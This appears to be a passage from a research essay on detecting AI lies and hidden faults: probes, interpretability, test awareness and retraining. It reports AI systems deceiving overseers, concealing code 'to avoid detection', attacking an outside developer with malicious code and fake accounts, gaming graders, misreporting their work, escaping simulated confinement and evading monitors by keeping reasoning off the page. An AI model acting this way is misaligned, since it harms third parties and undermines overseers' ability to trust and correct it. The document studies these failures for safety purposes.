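The typical result was weaker. Across the eight organisms, the best kind of probe had a median AUC of 90.8%, not far above the polygraph's 86% and 89%. A much simpler method did slightly better, with a median of 91.3%. It uses the model's next-word probabilities to measure how much more likely the model is to reply with an admission than a denial. On this test, reading the activations did no better than measuring what the model was likely to say.

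The probe may not have failed on the model organism that did badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence that the model may not have believed it was underperforming when they asked. After they added an example of its behavior to the conversation, the probe's AUC rose to 93%. This is good news about the probe, but the model would still give a false account of itself, and the probe would classify that account as sincere.

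The same problem is more acute in the Bird Labs organism. Its training made it promote the company only to business customers and behave like the original model with users of the free service. When free users asked about the hidden goal, it denied having one, and the probe caught 2% of those denials, no better than flagging 2% of statements at random. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier "persona" in some sense believes it has no such goal. An engineer may forget her own misconduct, but whether she knows about it doesn't depend on which kind of customer she is talking to.

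The tests also somewhat favored the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a second model could recognize from the written reasoning, which excluded lies that left no trace there. Each organism had its own probe, with a threshold based on honest answers about goals the researchers knew the organism didn't have. A developer inspecting a real model would be less sure which answers were honest.

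Another of their tests came closer to natural faults. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and nobody trained them to do so to test a probe. On 90 such questions, the probes' AUC was at least 98% for every model except the smallest. However, a Claude model decided which answers were false, and the researchers discarded every answer it wasn't very sure about, which removed the hardest cases.

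Probes also did well at catching sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave software agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. Their best probe reached an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions, and cost far less to run. The advantage was larger at a 1% false alarm rate, where a probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps. However, these agents were instructed to misbehave, and an agent that chooses to misbehave may think about it differently.

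### Detectors that failed on trained liars

Four months earlier, the same kind of evidence had looked much worse. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), built seven of the eight organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues later used. They compared several lie detectors using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

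The detectors that didn't read the written reasoning scored a median of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on models that had learned through training to hide something. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had far more training data and larger probes, which probably explains much of the improvement. The choice of measure may matter too, because a probe with a perfect AUC can still be useless in practice. Suppose every lie scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and every honest statement between 0.1 and 0.2. The AUC is 100%, but a threshold of 0.5 catches no lies, so the balanced accuracy is only 50%. The threshold is also easy to set wrongly. A 2025 study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an error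 in how the study's code set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

The researchers also asked how anyone knows that a model organism is lying. A model that learns to say the sky is green is lying only if it knows that this is false. It might instead have come to believe it, or produce the words by reflex. The researchers surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. They then built new ones whose written reasoning showed the belief. For example, one model reasons that the user is female, uses the feminine form in a French translation, and then tells the user it doesn't know their gender.

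This makes the test fairer but also circular, because researchers must already have a way to detect a lie to prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says. A probe can therefore have a proven record only on lies that some other method can find, but developers need it most for the lies that other methods can't detect.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish using lie detectors as one tool among many from using them to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%". They think the first is plausible and the second well out of reach. A short calculation shows how demanding the second is. Suppose an inspector starts with even odds that a model is lying about a hidden goal, and the Bird Labs probe, with 94% recall and 2% false alarms, raises no alarm. The chance that the model is lying falls to

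0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.98) = 5.8%

Even the best result on a planted fault leaves slightly too much doubt. A detector that catches 65% of lies and clears 65% of honest statements still misses 35% of the lies and wrongly flags 35% of the honest statements.

### When a model won't explain itself

A lie detector needs a statement to check, so finding out what a model is doing when it says nothing useful is a different task. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking inside a model helps with that task. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether logging is on and how risky a request is. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently cite a false rule.

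A language model acting as investigator saw ten decisions made by a copy of a model, along with the output of one inspection tool, and guessed the rule behind them. A second model then used that guess to predict the copy's other decisions. When copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measure how much the decision would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. Three more elaborate methods of interpreting the internals gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly detected which facts were in the text rather than which ones the copy was using.

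Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what inspection can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information the tool's output carries about the model's decision beyond what the example decisions, the model's explanation and the new case already reveal. If I is 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), inspection can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals everything, I is zero and inspection cannot raise accuracy. Inspection can therefore help most when the explanation reveals little about the decision.

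The copies had only about 2 billion weights, and the rules were simple. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle here are unlikely to succeed on harder problems. That seems fair for tools that have to discover a rule from scratch, although the probes for lies generally improved as models got larger. An AI's self-assessment makes inspection easier because it supplies a specific claim to test. But an inspector who tests only the model's claims will miss any fault that nobody asked about.

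### A clean-up with an innocent explanation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model's internals did not match its explanation. An early version of the model, working on an internal programming task, needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with extra privileges. It also made the code erase itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean.

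That is a reasonable thing for a programmer to want, but Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's activations in two ways. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into thousands of recurring patterns, or features, that people can label by looking at the texts that trigger each one most strongly. As the model ran its clean-up, features that the researchers associated with strategic manipulation became active. They also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model that Anthropic trained to put activations into words. It described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

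A suspicious reader might have guessed this, since the model had already called its approach "sneaky" in writing. The internals added evidence about the motive for the clean-up. The House committee couldn't settle the same kind of question about Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the manual. Anthropic rarely saw such cover-ups, and never in the final model.

In another case, the two tools gave different impressions. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a program, and the model planned to leave a place where the user could add it later. Features for secrecy and policy violation became active, but according to the verbalizer, the model considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong. An inspector who had looked only at the features would probably have concluded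 that the model thought it was doing wrong.

Researchers can test a feature's label by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model works. Anthropic amplified the "unsafe and risky code" feature while the model was searching for passwords it shouldn't have had. At moderate strength, the model searched less and often stopped and refused. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the idea of a forbidden act and a sense that it is bad. A high reading could therefore come from a model about to misbehave or from one about to refuse.

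In much of this work, the inspector was also an AI. The verbalizer was an earlier version of the model it described. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may invent details, but treats a recurring idea as solid evidence. In a separate search of training transcripts, Claude grouped and filtered the suspicious ones before people read the worst. In the FIBS study, Claude models judged which statements were lies. An AI inspector may have the same blind spots as the model it inspects, even if it isn't biased in that model's favor.

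### Less reasoning on the page

Written reasoning is the part of a model's thinking that people can check most easily, but it is becoming less revealing. In March 2026 OpenAI found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Better training on text and some design changes let a model do more without writing anything down. Some later training also makes models better at controlling what they write.

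AISI reached a similar conclusion by testing new models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

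One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. Until recently, the best result was a problem that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty. The result means that the model could do a good deal of thinking before any of it had to appear in the text, not that it was hiding anything.

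Mythos Preview shows how this can weaken a monitor. Anthropic instructed several models to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without arousing suspicion. When older models had plenty of room to reason, they mentioned the side task in their reasoning on nearly every attempt, and the monitor flagged them. Mythos Preview kept its written reasoning on the ordinary task. It completed the side task undetected only about 4% to 5% of the time, but that was more often than any earlier model.

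Probes should be less affected by this change, since they don't need the text. In the FIBS study, they detected lies with the reasoning removed and were generally more accurate on larger models. But researchers used written reasoning to establish that the model organisms were lying. If future models stop revealing their beliefs in text, probes may keep working but become harder to validate.

### How accurate inspection would have to be

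AI systems can be inspected today, but only to a limited extent. Anyone who has a model's weights can record everything it computes and use part of that record to judge whether a particular statement is a lie. Researchers know how often these judgments are wrong only for lies they planted or could confirm in some other way. They still know more about their error rates than polygraph examiners did, because they can run thousands of known lies through the same model under the same conditions.

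A certificate can also be false because of an honest mistake. Suppose a model approves 20 of 100 faulty programs, having overlooked the fault in 16 and known about it in 4. A perfect lie detector would catch only the 4. To catch the other 16, a developer still needs a reviewer with different blind spots.

In the earlier example, about 1% of the engineers' signatures were dishonest despite the threat of losing a license, and that rate can serve as a standard for a model's lies. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is lying about itself, and a probe with a 2% false alarm rate raises no alarm. The probe has to catch about 81% of lies to bring the remaining chance of a lie down to 1%. If it catches 94%, the chance falls to 0.3%, and the model's statement would be less likely to be dishonest than an engineer's signature.

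But the 94% came from a fault that the researchers had planted, and the probe caught only 2% of lies when the same model had a different kind of user. If a natural fault is equally likely to resemble either case, the probe would catch 48% of lies on average and leave a 2.7% chance of a lie, which is higher than the engineer's. To match her, a developer would have to be about 86% sure that the fault was of the kind the probe can detect.

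Real examples of lying would be the best evidence, and it might not take many. A probe that really caught only 81% of lies would catch 15 out of 15 about 4% of the time, so a perfect record on 15 unrelated natural lies would be fairly strong evidence that it did better. Somebody would have to find those lies without the probe, preferably without relying on the model's written reasoning. AISI has done something similar for cheating on tests, using examples people identified by hand to estimate how much its monitor misses. It still treats its counts as a minimum, because they leave out cheating that neither the monitor nor the people noticed.

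## Whether retraining and repeated testing can make up for the missing safeguards

Collecting lies that occur naturally is slow, but a developer can also give a model the same faulty program a thousand times and count how often the model approves it. An engineer would remember the program the second time, and by the third she would know she was being tested. A new instance of the model remembers no earlier trials, so they can't influence its answer.

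Because a model is a file of numbers, its developer can also change one detail of a case and rerun it, restore an earlier version, or train another version with some of the material left out and compare the two. A correction to the weights reaches every copy at once, while Boeing would have had to retrain its 1,500 representatives one by one. If these tools worked well enough, it would matter much less that a model has no professional license that could be revoked.

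### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose a developer plants a fault in a payment program, so that it charges some customers twice, and asks a model 300 times whether the program is sound. The model approves it 12 times. The estimated false-pass rate for this fault is 12 ÷ 300, or 4%, and the usual measure of its uncertainty is

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n] = √[0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300] = 1.1 percentage points

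The true rate probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so between about 2% and 6%.

If the model never approves the program, the same formula gives an uncertainty of zero, which can't be right. A model that approved it once in a thousand trials would produce the same clean record about three times in four. It makes more sense to ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. A model with a false-pass rate of p gets through 300 trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

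p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure would rule out rates above about 0.1%.

The FAA published no figure this precise about Boeing's certifiers. Whether a 1% false-pass rate is good enough depends on how much work the model certifies. If it reviews a million programs a year and a tenth are faulty, it will pass 1,000 faulty programs, far more than any engineer could sign off on.

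Testing a model on one fault 300 times also shows little about how it handles other faults. A model might always miss one kind of fault in ten and always catch the rest. A developer who picked one kind at random and tested it 300 times would then have a 90% chance of seeing a perfect record, even though the model approves a tenth of all faulty work. Testing 300 different faults once each would almost certainly expose the problem, but somebody has to think of them, and they will tend to be ones that people already know to look for.

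### Sending a model back to the moment before an attack

Changing one detail at a time can show why a model did something, which is hard to learn by asking it. An example comes from AISI's security tests in July 2026, which included nine runs in which Claude Mythos 5 broke the rules. In the worst run, the model attacked a software developer who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to the developer's public project and used fake accounts to press for approval. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to put the malicious code back. The model gave a false assurance about its own work, but nobody approved the code.

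Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code. On long tasks, a model's history can grow longer than the model can hold, so the system replaces it with a summary. The AISI researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the developer and the rules.

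After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but after all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Such an instruction would normally come from the user or operator, which might give it more weight than a line in a summary.

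A supervisor who had asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would hurt anyone would therefore have received the right answer but learned nothing about what the model was going to do. Six of the seven models in the experiment showed a gap between what they said and what they did, although when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three, all of them Claude models. People also break rules they can recite, but nobody can put an engineer back into exactly the same situation 25 times to measure how often, as researchers can with a model.

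The researchers also examined how the models justified themselves, listing 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason for treating the developer as part of the test. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that an AI ran the project because it contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than the other models, including less capable Claude models. All the invalid reasons favored the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas careless errors would presumably have sometimes favored the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, probably in the service of finishing the task. They admit that much of the evidence consists of the models' own words.

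### Investigations that depend on an invitation

METR wants outside researchers to be able to do this kind of work after every serious incident. It published its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst.

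An investigation would first establish what happened, including whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether it would have gone further under other conditions. Then it would look for the cause, for instance a particular stage of training that rewarded similar behavior, and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. The investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations
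- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data with an AI classifier, to see how often anything similar happened during training
- ideally, train versions of the model without parts of the data and compare their behavior.

The last item comes closest to a proper experiment on where a character fault came from, and it has no human equivalent, because nobody can repeat an engineer's career without her first employer. It is also the most demanding item, because it requires repeating some of the training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

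METR has no legal power to demand any of this, as a congressional committee could, so it gets what the developer offers. At OpenAI, it got six days, and its investigation dealt mostly with the week from July 7 to 13. Anthropic itself assembled the cybersecurity test transcripts that it planned to share with METR. Even AISI, a government body that worked closely with Anthropic, lacked the information about training that it needed to explain Mythos 5's behavior with confidence.

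### Going back three days

Developers already use these powers on their own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem the company noticed in February while training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, an automatic scorer marks the results, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its programs, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier, changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits, and resumed training.

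Restoring an earlier version works only if the developer notices the change and knows roughly when it began. By the spring, Anthropic was creating new training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as scorers that a model could cheat. Some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks had stayed in use too long. Developers can conveniently correct every copy of a model at once, but a flawed training task also affects them all.

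To find out what the flawed tasks do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have. It then tested the model in simulations, some of which drew on the summer's incidents at AISI and OpenAI. The model broke out of its simulated confinement and attacked simulated outside systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The model did nothing as bad before the extra training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

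That is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to much worse conduct, because the two versions differed only in the extra training. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents. Training on 80 known bad tasks is far more concentrated exposure than training on a mix of a few bad tasks and many good ones, and Anthropic claims only that flawed tasks were probably part of the cause.

### Lessons that fix only the test

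Finding the cause of a fault helps only if the developer can then fix it. The obvious way is to train the model on many situations like the one where it misbehaved, along with the right response. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using the simulated company scenarios in which models had resorted to blackmail. They averaged misbehavior over three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

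| Additional training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| A similar amount, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The first attempt was disappointing, even though every example showed an AI doing the right thing in almost the same situation. Adding the reasons for the behavior helped far more. The advice in the last row worked as well with a small fraction of the text, although in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no actions to take. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution.

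Training on cases like the test improved test results but did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on advice improved results on both the test and the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. A developer that trains on its own test therefore risks making the test unreliable without fixing the misbehavior.

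Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the drop lasted through later training. But after this training, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The difference persisted even in Opus 4.5, so when a developer asks a model about its values, the answers may reflect what the model has learned about a character called Claude.

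The researchers acknowledge that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, tested a limited set of situations, and don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't think the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an early result that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made little difference to its behavior in realistic tests. The effects that did appear tended to fade after the model's later training in reasoning.

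Some of this conflict may come from different documents, models and tests. But AISI's findings on Mythos 5 also suggest that such lessons can fail to carry over. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onward, presumably including Mythos 5. When asked, Mythos 5 could say why the attack was wrong, but it attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a model will look best in a self-assessment, which is usually an answer to a direct question.

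### Paying for clean reports

A developer might train a model directly to give good self-reports. But the developer can see the reports more easily than the conduct, and may end up rewarding only the reports. Suppose a model cuts corners on 20 of 100 tasks and admits it on 10 of them, so 90 of its reports are clean. If the developer gives a point for each clean report, the model can earn the last 10 points either by doing those 10 tasks properly or by no longer admitting that it cut corners. If cutting corners also earns points on the task, staying silent scores higher. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so the model can learn to stay silent without planning to deceive. The developer could end up with 100 clean reports, the same 20 badly done tasks, and no admissions.

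Rewarding a model for admitting faults can lead it to add too many disclaimers, as Anthropic found with its own model. When a report hedges everything, readers can't tell which fault is real.

AI systems already write clean reports about bad work, although nobody has shown that this kind of reward caused them to. In November 2026 a researcher on the forum LessWrong tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and at first thought the automatic grader was wrong to accuse it, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked fine. On a closer look, the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the code, and the difference changed what the code did (peralice 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes write-ups that persuaded reviewers an AI had achieved something it hadn't,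 occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for exactly that type of cheating. It adds that AIs that start their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to a gentler review.

The remedy is to score a model's report against what the model did, for instance on tasks where the developer planted the fault or recorded every step. An honest admission then gets the same reward as an honest "no problems found". This scoring is only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of what the model did, and the developer doesn't know about the most worrying faults.

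Training a model until a detector stops raising alarms can teach it to avoid the alarms instead of the misconduct, so the methods for finding hidden faults need some protection.

### When the model recognizes the test

Any conclusion drawn from repeated testing depends on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That assumption may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In October 2026, this problem led Anthropic and AISI to interpret favorable results differently.

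After examining the July attack, AISI built 100 simulated security exercises in which a model could try to solve its task by attacking an outsider. Eight models took part:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
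| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The bottom two rows show that a score of 0% can mean little unless we know why the model held back. GPT-5.5 mostly did so because it expected the attack to be too difficult, which gives no reason to expect a more capable successor to hold back.

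The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI both published analyses on October 23 and agreed on the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI said it couldn't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of alignment. The newer Claude models did both much more often.

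A simple formula shows what is at stake. If a model recognizes a share r of its tests, the misconduct that the tester observes is

observed rate = r × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and the tester observes misconduct in 1% of runs. If the model recognizes half its tests, it misbehaves in 2% of the rest. If it recognizes 90%, it misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Running more tests would measure the 1% more precisely, but it would not show how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't recognize a test. The 300 clean trials from earlier have the same problem. If the model recognized 270 of them, the other 30 rule out only misconduct rates above about 10%.

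The formula also gives some support to Anthropic. If Opus 5 were as prone to attack as Mythos 5, at 60%, it would have had to recognize the test in more than 98% of runs for recognition alone to bring its rate down to 1%. That is possible, especially if a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, but it seems more likely that training accounts for some of the difference. We can't tell how much from the 1% score. A model that recognized 80% of the tests and attacked in 5% of the rest would also have scored 1%, and a 5% chance of attacking a stranger is still very bad.

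Testers can measure how knowing about a test affects a model by changing only whether the model is told. peralice took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they suggest that models can become sensitive to being tested from one generation to the next.

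In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internals, and a judge scored whether a sense of being tested had shaped something the model chose to do. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that the company didn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to discount the good results slightly or heavily.

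Researchers have some partial remedies. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, which looked like a success, but the model had realized when it was being tested. For the pre-release audit, Anthropic's interpretability researchers then reduced the model's internal sense of being tested so that they could observe how it behaved. An auditor can't do this to a factory manager who knows an inspection is under way.

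The other approach is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) reported that none of the models tried could reliably tell its tests from real use. But newer models may be harder to fool. In AISI's later exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, which makes its 32% figure difficult to interpret.

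Models also make the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing them as part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behavior seriously even when the model has said that nothing is real. Good behavior deserves much less weight if the model recognized the test. In Gujarat, the surprise visits worked because auditors couldn't tell which readings somebody would check. A developer can do something similar by examining a random sample of the model's real work after release, but this catches faults only after the model has had a chance to do harm.

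An experiment could settle the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic could give one copy of the saved version of Mythos 5 the newer alignment training, leave another copy unchanged, and compare how often each attacks when its sense of being tested is reduced. AISI has shared its transcripts with METR for an independent review, but the transcripts aren't enough to settle the question, and the saved versions and the training data belong to Anthropic.
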